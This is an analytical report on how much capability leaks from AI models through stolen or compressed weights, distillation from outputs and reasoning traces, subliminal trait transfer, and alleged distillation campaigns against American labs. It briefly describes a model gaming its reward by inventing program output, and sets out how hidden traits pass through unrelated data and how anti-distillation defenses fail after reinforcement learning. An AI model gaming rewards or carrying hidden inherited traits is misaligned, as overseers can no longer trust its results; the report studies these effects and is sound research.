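| | 3.01 | 19% | 65.5% | 89% |
| | 2.26 | 14% | 61.2% | 80% |
| | 1.5 | 9% | 48.5% | 52% |

Repairing the smaller model took a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in its original pretraining. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the repaired model's abilities must have come almost entirely from the compressed weights.

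The larger model lost much more, perhaps because the team repaired it with only 50 million tokens. Even the smaller model was damaged more than its MMLU score shows. At 1.15 bits, its perplexity on web text rose from about 27 to 40, so it predicted the text noticeably worse.

Brown and colleagues claim that model weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs. Their capability tests support compression of about 14 times for the small model and less for the larger one. The more extreme claims rest on Llama 3 70B, which they think might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold compression. They found that the compressed weights were still close to the originals on average, but did not test what the compressed model could do. A model can lose a layer and keep its MMLU score but still fail at competition maths, so a small average error in the weights is weak evidence that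 a frontier model's most valuable skills would survive compression.

### Which partial leaks matter

The number of leaked bytes is a poor measure of how much capability has leaked. The compressed version of Qwen2-1.5B takes up 7% of the original's space and keeps nearly all of its MMLU score. But Qwen3-8B with only 90% of its layers solves almost no AIME problems, even though those layers are all at full precision.

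A model's width and last layer are nearly useless to someone who wants its capabilities. They help identify a model or detect an update, and the width gives a rough idea of the model's size. A few layers from the middle of a network are probably not much more useful, unless they contain an architectural idea that a rival can reuse.

A copy stored at 4 bits per weight gives a thief nearly all of a model's capabilities, as the miqu leak showed. A file with a fifth of its layers missing does too, if the thief can download the public model the owner started from. An owner who fine-tunes a public model therefore can't rely on keeping part of the weights secret, unless that part contains everything the private training changed.

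The intermediate cases are uncertain. A copy at one or two bits per weight probably keeps much of the model's knowledge, but nobody in these studies checked whether it can still reason at length. A model trained from scratch with a few layers missing may answer factual questions well but fail at long tasks. Its value depends on whether the thief has the processors and data to train replacement layers. A thief who can use the original model as a customer could use its answers as part of that data.

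## How much capability passes through a model's final answers?

Someone without access to any of a model's weights can still collect its answers and train a student model on them. Researchers first developed this method to shrink their own models. They could see every probability the teacher model computed, which a customer usually can't.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to match a large one. The large network gives each possible answer i a logit zᵢ, and this formula turns the logits into probabilities:

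qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it moves the probabilities closer together, so that unlikely answers count for more in training. If q stands for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, training tries to minimise

L(soft) = − Σₖ qₖ · log pₖ

over all possible answers k. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

The probabilities a teacher model gives to wrong answers are useful because they show how it generalises. The teacher may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still far more than the chance it gives to a carrot. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74, which closes 91% of the gap.

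Hinton and his co-authors then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. Once they had corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on translation, where each answer is a whole sentence. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible translation t of a source sentence s:

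L(sequence) = − Σₜ q(t | s) · log p(t | s)

There are far too many possible sentences to add up. Kim and Rush therefore kept only one, ŷ, the best translation that a search of the teacher's likely outputs could find:

L(text) = − log p(ŷ | s)

Training on a teacher model's final answers is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the teacher writes the examples. A customer who receives only text has to train this way. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the loss as the limit of the soft loss as the temperature approaches zero, when the top answer takes all the probability.

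Training on a teacher's text discards most of what the teacher computed. In the German–English tests, the teacher assigned an average probability of only 1.3% to the chosen sentence and 2.8% to the five best sentences combined. But on English–German, students trained on the teacher's sentences did better than students trained on the original translations and the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. On Thai–English, the two methods did about equally well.

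A copier can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question repeatedly. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 8%, a hundred sampled answers will show roughly those proportions. But measuring a probability of one in a million, like some of those in the digit experiment, would take millions of samples.

### Alpaca, Vicuna and "the false promise"

The first well-known imitations of commercial chatbots appeared in March 2023, within weeks of the LLaMA leak. To build *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on these took three hours on eight processors and cost under $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model won 89.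 The team warned that its test was small and that Alpaca often made things up, as when it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

LMSYS introduced *Vicuna* on 30 March 2023. It had fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, for around $300, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693, so Vicuna earned 92% of ChatGPT's score. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The points depended on the opponent, since Vicuna scored 694 on the same questions when GPT-4 compared it with the original LLaMA. The original LLaMA scored 513 in that comparison, which suggests that much of the 92% did not come from ChatGPT.

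Results like these led many people to think that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion weights) on imitation data, most of it ChatGPT conversations from public sources. The datasets ranged from 300,000 to 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and judged around 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good or better.

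Benchmarks, however, showed that training on the broad set of conversations did not improve the students' general knowledge, programming or recall of facts, and it made some scores worse. More data did not help. One student explained a point about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the raters', which is another reason to doubt Vicuna's 92%.

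A larger base model did raise the scores. Gudibande's team argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from its pretraining than LLaMA had, and that an imitation dataset perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data could not make up the difference. In their view, fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. It can also do harm, because a model trained to state facts it hasn't learned may start to guess. But they varied the quality of the base model mostly by changing its size, so their experiments are weaker evidence about other ways of improving it.

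### Style, skills and facts

ChatGPT's qualities passed unevenly to the students, as the share of the gap recovered (calculated from the team's figures) shows. In the style rows, the ChatGPT column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

| What the team measured | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT | Share of the gap recovered |
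|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Facts, 7B model, trained on broad conversations | 17% | 10% | 31% | −50% |
| Facts, 13B model, trained on broad conversations | 20% | 15% | 31% | −45% |
| Facts, 7B model, trained on factual questions | 17% | 22% | 31% | 36% |
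| Facts, 13B model, trained on factual questions | 20% | 27% | 31% | 64% |

The student models also learned from ChatGPT to refuse dubious requests, and their answers became less toxic, although nobody had written safety examples for them.

The rows on facts are harder to interpret. The targeted training set had about 6,000 short questions and answers, which can't cover much of Wikipedia. The test also required an exact match, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a few words. The drop after training on broad conversations doesn't prove that the students forgot anything, because a chatty answer can contain the right name and still fail the test.

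Training a copy on one skill has worked better than broad imitation. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that researchers have reported substantial gains from distilling a single skill, such as mathematics or programming, and that a copier can use all its prompts on the most valuable skill.

How much a student model learns from final answers depends on the skill. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on a larger Qwen model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student scored 67.8% on a set of competition maths problems when the answers included the working, but only 31.4% when they gave just the results. Removing the working did not lower programming scores, presumably because a finished program already contains the steps of the solution. These scores don't show how much either student gained from the teacher, because they only compare the two students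 with each other. The student trained on bare results may have learned to skip working that it would otherwise have done.

Jiang also tried to spoil the training data. Having another model reword the answers made almost no difference. Replacing 30% of them with deliberately wrong ones lowered the student's chat score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its maths and programming scores stayed within about 3% of their earlier values. This suggests that the student already knew the mathematics, rather than learning most of it from the teacher, and was mainly learning how to set out a solution, as Gudibande's team would have predicted.

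Their broader claim that imitation falls short in programming and problem solving has not held up. The Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs became very good at competition mathematics. Written-out reasoning and a much better base model than LLaMA both contributed to that result.

The claim that the base model matters most still looks right, but it is less reassuring for owners than it was in 2023, because anyone can now download a strong one. There is less new evidence on broad factual knowledge, since few experiments directly measure how many facts a student model learns. Poor transfer of facts may not matter much to a copier, because most of what a chatbot knows comes from public text, and a good base model has already learned from similar text. The exception is knowledge the original model learned from private or licensed data.

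### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A student can gain broad abilities from its teacher if the copier has enough data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation on the scale of pretraining. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many as in Gudibande's largest set. They measured each model's loss on new text, where a lower loss means better predictions, and found that this formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

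L(S) = L(T) + F · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

F = L(T)^(−c₀) · (1 + (L(T) / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ · f₁)

L(S) is the student's loss, and L(T) is the teacher's. N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The bracketed term in the first line shrinks as N and D grow, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher.

F describes how hard this teacher is for this student to imitate. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so L(T) / L₀ compares the teacher with the student trained alone. The constant d₁ sets the ratio at which F starts to behave differently, f₁ controls how sudden the shift is, and c₀ and c₁ control how fast F changes on either side of that ratio. The team fitted these and the remaining constants to its experiments. The teacher's size and training data affect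 the student only through L(T).

When the teacher improves, its loss L(T) falls but the student's shortfall F rises. Suppose a better teacher has a loss of 2.2 instead of 2.4, but the shortfall grows from 0.2 to 0.5. The student's loss then rises from 2.6 to 2.7, so the better teacher produces a worse student. These numbers are invented, but Busbridge's team saw the effect in its experiments. As the teachers improved, the students' probabilities moved further from theirs, until the students no longer benefited from a better teacher. The team attributes this "capacity gap" to a difference between teacher and student in the ability to learn, which depends on more than the number of weights. A rival with a weak student may therefore do better with a mediocre teacher than with the best model on the market.

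The formula can't predict that a student will beat its teacher, because its second term can't be negative, but students did beat their teachers in some of the experiments.

Distillation beats ordinary training with the same computation only under two conditions. First, the student's training computation must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size, because ordinary training always catches up with enough data. Second, the teacher must already exist or have some other use. If a developer must train a teacher just to produce one student, it would do better to use all the computation to train the student directly. A copier meets the second condition because somebody else has already trained the teacher.

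A paying customer should expect less than the formula predicts, since Busbridge's student models learned from all of the teacher's probabilities. A lower loss on web text doesn't guarantee better mathematics or programming either. But companies have made good models by using distillation in pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini among the families in which it produced more capable models than ordinary training, though they also cite a study that found the opposite. The "false promise" therefore applies best to training on small collections of broad conversation.

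Buying 512 billion tokens of text might be affordable. At half a cent per thousand tokens, RAND's upper limit for the cost of generating text, they would cost about $2.6 million. Commercial prices can be higher, and the model's owner might well notice such a large order.

### Traits hidden in unrelated answers

Hinton's student learned about 3s from pictures of other digits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a stranger effect in language models, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment in four steps. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. They fine-tune a student on those answers, then ask the student about its favourite animal.

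*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example in which the training data looks like "845, 778, 982" and never mentions cats, yet the student may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in an open Qwen model.

The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the mathematical reason Cloud's team gave for this. If two networks start from the same weights, then under certain conditions training one on the other's outputs moves it in a similar direction, whatever those outputs are about. Cloud's team found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights.

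*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises another explanation, in which telling the teacher to love cats works much like adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, and the student learns to add a similar list. A different base model arranges its internal state differently, so the same list would probably mean something else in that model.

Skills can pass in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters and collected its answers to ordinary instructions. A fresh copy of the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A copy trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training stayed at 26.6% accuracy.

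Later experiments show that a shared starting model helps a lot but isn't necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but smaller runs with two repeats showed the same gap.

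Tang and her co-authors varied what teacher and student had in common. They trained control students on numbers from unbiased models, then counted how often a student of a biased teacher gave the favoured animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column shows the typical rise, in percentage points, among only the students that exceeded every control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise |
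|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These were small models with simple preferences. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after enough training to degrade the student's general use of language.

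Students that could see the teacher's probabilities depended much less on starting from the same model as the teacher. In that version of the experiment, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But when the team left the names of animals out of the comparison, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. The larger model seems to have mostly learned the teacher's raised probability for the animal's name, which any student can learn from directly but customers who receive only text can't see.

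A rival whose base model differs from the teacher's will probably learn mainly what the answers state or demonstrate. To gain the teacher's skill at finding software flaws, it has to collect answers about software flaws, since answers about cooking are unlikely to teach much of that skill. This limits what a broad collection of chat logs can give away, but the rival is also less likely to inherit the teacher's hidden quirks.

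But if the owner built the closed model on a public one, as Mistral built miqu on Llama 2, a rival could fine-tune the same public model and might pick up traits that nobody can see in the collected answers. Ordinary prose is also riskier than lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which a teacher model's influence passed through natural language to students from other model families. Tang and colleagues report the same for preferences, even when the text had been filtered.

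## How much more passes when the student also sees the reasoning?

A reasoning trace is text, so a copier can fine-tune a student on it just as on final answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts training on such traces among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. Experiments support that concern for students trained only by fine-tuning. Traces seem to matter less for students that then undergo reinforcement learning, though two studies from autumn 2026 differ on how much less.

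### Why working teaches more than a result

If a student sees only the answer to 47 × 36, which is 1,692, it has to learn to produce that answer in a single pass through its layers, and the example doesn't show how. The working is easier to imitate: 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 6 = 282, and 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. Each step is small enough for one pass, and the student can use the numbers it has written down in later steps. It also learns a procedure that works for 58 × 23, which it may never have seen.

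On hard problems, a reasoning trace also shows failed attempts. A finished proof contains only the approach that worked, while the trace may show the model trying two others first, reaching a contradiction and going back. A student can learn from this when to check a result and when to drop an approach.

However, the visible answer also contains some of the working. In the DistillGuard experiment, the student scored less than half as well on competition maths when it trained on final results without the working. Jiang had turned off the teacher's separate reasoning mode, so the missing steps were ones a customer would normally see. A provider that hides the reasoning trace but still explains its solutions therefore gives away some of the reasoning. Cutting the teacher's answers off after 512 tokens lowered none of the student's three scores by more than 7%, probably because most of the answers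 were short anyway.

A student can also learn bad reasoning from a trace. In a competition run by the chip company Nvidia, about 4,000 teams tried to improve the reasoning of the same open model. Nvidia's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* reports that many of the top teams trained the model on worked solutions, and that the strongest teams checked or repaired the solutions first, because a convincing trace may contain a false shortcut. A copier can easily throw out traces that end in a wrong answer, but has a harder time finding those that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, such as two mistakes that cancel out.

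### DeepSeek-R1's students

The best-known figures come from DeepSeek's paper of January 2025. The company fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 samples made with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. It also trained one of the same base models, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights, by reinforcement learning alone. The scores are from the AIME, which has 30 problems a year.

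| Model | AIME 2024 | Problems solved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 14 |
| Qwen 32B after training on R1's samples | 72.6% | 22 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 24 |

The student reached 91% of its teacher's score. The share of the gap recovered also depends on the base model's score before distillation, which isn't included in these figures but makes little difference here. The share would be 91% if the base model had scored zero, and 89% if it had scored 15.7%, like Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Ettinger's team measured a similar score for the same student, so DeepSeek's figure looks sound.

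A stricter comparison starts from what the small model could achieve without a teacher:

(72.6 − 47.0) / (79.8 − 47.0) = 25.6 / 32.8 = 0.78

Training on R1's samples closed 78% of the gap to R1 that reinforcement learning had left. This doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, because DeepSeek compared the student with a model trained by reinforcement learning, not with one trained only on R1's final answers. The reinforcement-learning model's score of 47.0% also depends on how long and how well DeepSeek ran that training. And competition maths is the kind of subject in which written steps should help most.

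### Can a thousand examples teach an ability?

Researchers from Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI used far fewer examples in early 2025. According to The Decoder's *Getting the right data and telling it to 'wait' turns an LLM*, they started with nearly 60,000 questions and answers and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and clearly written. Each came with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion weights on these examples and called the result s1.

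The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours, which would cost about $14 at the $2 an hour used earlier. On maths benchmarks, s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Some of this came from a technique unrelated to Gemini. When s1 was about to stop, the software could add the word "Wait", which made it go back over its answer. Adding the word more times improved the scores.

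People disagree about whether so few examples can teach a model a new ability or only bring out one it already had. A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics, and training s1 on the full set, which was 59 times larger, gave no better results. If the model had been learning new mathematics from the examples, it should have learned more from the larger set, unless the added examples were so much worse that they cancelled the benefit.

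The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities* describes work that also suggests training brings out abilities a model already has. A team from IN.AI, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University found that base models already have core skills such as correcting their own errors. The team suggested that the models may pick up habits like double-checking from online forum discussions, and that reinforcement learning mostly recombines what they learned in pretraining.

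But reinforcement learning should also bring out an ability the base model already has, and when DeepSeek tried it on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, the result scored 25.6 points below the distilled version. The choice of examples also mattered. When the s1 team picked its 1,000 examples at random, or by only one of its three criteria, the results were up to 30% worse. The IN.AI team found that fine-tuning on long reasoning worked better than on short reasoning, and made later reinforcement learning more effective.

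The most likely explanation is that a base model needs only a few examples to start reasoning at length and checking its work, but many more to learn methods for particular kinds of hard problem. Nobody has cleanly separated these two effects. If any thousand good worked solutions are enough, owners of closed models gain little protection by hiding their models' reasoning traces.

### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

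DeepSeek's distilled students stopped after fine-tuning, but a serious rival would probably go on to reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues compared the possible orders of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on eight small base models. Both methods used the same questions. The smallest student learned from a 1.5-billion-weight model, and the others learned from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three sets of maths problems.

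| Student | Base model | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | not tested |
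| Qwen Math 7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | not tested |
| Llama 8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not tested |

Combining the traces with reinforcement learning worked best for all five models on which the team had the resources to try it. But the traces made a substantial difference for only two of them. The lead over reinforcement learning alone was 6.2 points for Llama and 6.8 for Gemma, and only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the three Qwen models.

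Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in seven of eight cases. This is surprising because a right-or-wrong mark gives at most about one bit of information on a whole attempt, while a written solution gives tens to thousands of bits. The result also seems to contradict DeepSeek's, probably because the teachers differed. R1 was far stronger than anything a 32-billion-weight model could become on its own, and it supplied 800,000 samples. Javaheri and colleagues used one solution per question from a teacher trained with much the same reinforcement learning as the students, so its traces contained less that a student could not discover on its own.

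The one exception is Qwen Math 7B, which tended to answer by writing a Python program and then making up its output. This often gave the right answer, so reinforcement learning rewarded it. Distillation removed the habit because the teacher never solved problems that way. The teacher's traces gave the student a better way of working, which reinforcement learning on its own attempts had failed to do.

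The share of the gap recovered can also easily mislead about how much the teacher passed on. Distillation closed 29% of the gap between the smallest student and its teacher, which scored 64.6%, but reinforcement learning closed 40% without the student seeing any of the teacher's output. A good deal of the Llama 3B model's rise from 0.8% to 33.4% on grade-school maths after distillation probably also came from learning to give answers in a usable form.

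### What a student can sometimes solve

To see why the two kinds of training work well together, it helps to look past the average score. Pass@k is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, pass@k shows roughly which problems are within the model's reach at all.

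Suppose a test has two problems. After reinforcement learning, a student solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. A distilled student solves the first 60% of the time and the second 5% of the time.

| Student | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |
| After distillation | 32.5% | 99.7% |

The distilled student scores lower on a normal test but can solve both problems. These numbers are invented, but Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more at high k.

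Distillation penalises the student heavily for assigning low probability to text the teacher writes. The loss, −log p, is 0.7 when the student assigns the text a probability of 1 in 2, and 6.9 when it assigns 1 in 1,000. The student therefore learns to give some probability to every approach the teacher uses, including those it can't yet carry out reliably. As a result, it makes more mistakes but sometimes solves problems it never solved before.

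Reinforcement learning works only with the student's own attempts, so the student concentrates on what it can already do and may stop trying anything else. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reward. With eight attempts at the second problem, the student with a 5% success rate has a 34% chance of getting at least one right, which reinforcement learning can then build on. The student with a 0% success rate can't learn the problem this way because it never produces a correct attempt.

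So distillation increases the number of problems the student can solve at least some of the time, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably. Combining the two gave the best accuracy in these experiments and sometimes a higher pass@k.

High pass@k scores need some care. The team drew 256 answers to each question and calculated the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a correct one. If c answers are correct, this is

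pass@k = 1 − C(256 − c, k) / C(256, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A student with only two correct answers out of 256 gets 75% at k = 128. Some of those rare successes could be lucky guesses, since the marking looks at the final result and not at the steps.

### Full traces and summaries

The student may not need the teacher's exact reasoning if distillation only has to give reinforcement learning a starting point. Javaheri and colleagues tested this on the Llama model with 3 billion weights. They trained one copy on the teacher's full reasoning and another on text rebuilt from the final answers and summaries of that reasoning. The copy trained on the full reasoning did better after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning the copies performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of problems.

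On those two sets, students trained on full traces before reinforcement learning scored 21.5%, compared with 16.1% for reinforcement learning alone. A summary with the key steps and results evidently kept most of what produced that gain. On the easier set, though, training on the rebuilt text sometimes made the student forget more of what it could already do.

The team got the same result with two commercial teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. It also trained a student on the summaries from Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces to compare them with.

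Experiments that alter the wording of a teacher's traces, instead of shortening them, had similar results. In one method, the provider shifts the teacher's choice of words so that its traces make worse training material. The team applied this at three strengths to the teacher of its smallest student. All three hurt the student after fine-tuning, but the damage from the two milder ones had almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The strongest had a lasting effect, but it also cut the teacher's own score by 86%, so the student was learning from a very bad teacher.

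This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even clean traces had added only 1.3 points to what that student achieved with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered ones had little gain to reduce. But it fits with Jiang's experiment, in which the student trained on the most heavily reworded answers did slightly better at maths (69.4%) than the one trained on the originals. The student seems to need the steps of the teacher's solution rather than the exact wording.

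### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

Mathematics is a narrow test, and owners of closed models worry more about skills such as breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how such skills pass from teacher to student. Every run started from the same pretrained student. The baseline students learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other students also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning.

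The teacher did harmless tasks in programming and defensive security. The concern was that a student trained on such material could gain skills that also work for attacks.

OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, students with exact traces usually did better than those without. After further training, they stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and with less, the students without exact traces did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* likewise reports that after reinforcement learning the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when a model may use more computation while it works on a task.

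O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, omits that condition and says only that students with exact traces outperformed the others after fine-tuning and light reinforcement learning. None of these three accounts gives scores, so it is hard to tell whether the advantage was large. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. It also has a commercial reason to keep its reasoning private, but a company looking only for a convenient result would be unlikely to report that the summaries won at smaller budgets.

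There are two plausible reasons the budget matters. A student that has copied long reasoning may need many tokens to finish. In Nvidia's competition, long traces with the right logic still failed when the model ran out of tokens. Or, if a larger budget means more attempts, exact traces might increase the number of tasks a student can sometimes solve without making it more reliable, which would match the pass@k results.

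### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Javaheri and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths problems | Cyber skills, learned from programming and defensive security |
| Alternative to exact traces | Text rebuilt from summaries and answers | Summaries, answers and tool use, as users see them |
| After fine-tuning | Exact traces ahead | Exact traces usually ahead |
| After reinforcement learning | Essentially no gap | Exact traces ahead only with a large budget |

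The results agree about fine-tuning, and they may not conflict on the rest. Javaheri and colleagues limited answers in their tests to 2,048 tokens, a page or two of text. Allowing 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning made no difference, presumably because the problems didn't need longer answers. A simulated attack on a company network, like the one AISI used, can take up to 100 million tokens. If exact traces help mainly with long reasoning, an experiment on short maths problems would not show the benefit.

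The alternatives to exact traces also differed. A student that sees only summaries may learn to write summaries, whereas text rebuilt at full length is closer to reasoning. OpenAI's comparison may therefore have somewhat overstated the advantage of exact traces, and a rival that prepares its material better might outperform OpenAI's baseline students.

Model size is the larger uncertainty. The students given both kinds of training in the Oxford-led study had at most 3 billion weights, and a rival's model might have hundreds of times as many. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the traces of larger models might contain something useful that a summary leaves out. They expect their result to carry over to long programming tasks, because a model working on one produces many visible intermediate outputs, but they haven't tested that.

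Current evidence suggests that hiding the reasoning hinders a copier most if it can't do reinforcement learning afterwards, which is more likely for a small group with a few processors than for a large laboratory. A capable laboratory can probably get most of what it needs from summaries and worked answers in subjects where it can check results automatically. Exact reasoning traces could still help a good deal on long tasks, and in subjects such as research planning, where there is no easy way to grade the student's attempts.

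Reasoning traces may also become less useful to copy. According to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026), Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training at ByteDance, expects models to think more in internal numbers and less in readable words, which would leave copiers with stranger and less valuable text. He was defending ByteDance's decision not to distil other firms' models, so he had a reason to play down the benefits of distillation.

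## How much have the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026 contributed?

American companies and agencies accuse many of ByteDance's Chinese competitors of distilling American models on a vast scale. The evidence that these competitors collected the models' outputs is fairly strong, but the evidence about how much the outputs helped them is much weaker, and a lot of it comes from people with an interest in the answer.

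### The allegations

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 set off the first big dispute. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" the same month, according to Wildeford and Bearman in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories.

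On 23 February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

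Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes much larger campaigns, the biggest by Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges between May and July. In June, Anthropic had told two senators that Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. Either Alibaba sped up greatly after 5 June or Anthropic at first missed much of the earlier traffic.

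The US government has taken up the accusations. ASIS International reports that a White House memo from April 2026 alleged "coordinated campaigns" to extract capabilities from American models. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of building its flagship model with Anthropic's technology, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The strongest claim came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

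The agencies list the American models that each company copied from. They say DeepSeek used the models on its list between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5, in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then this part of the list is not evidence about the original R1, which started the dispute. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

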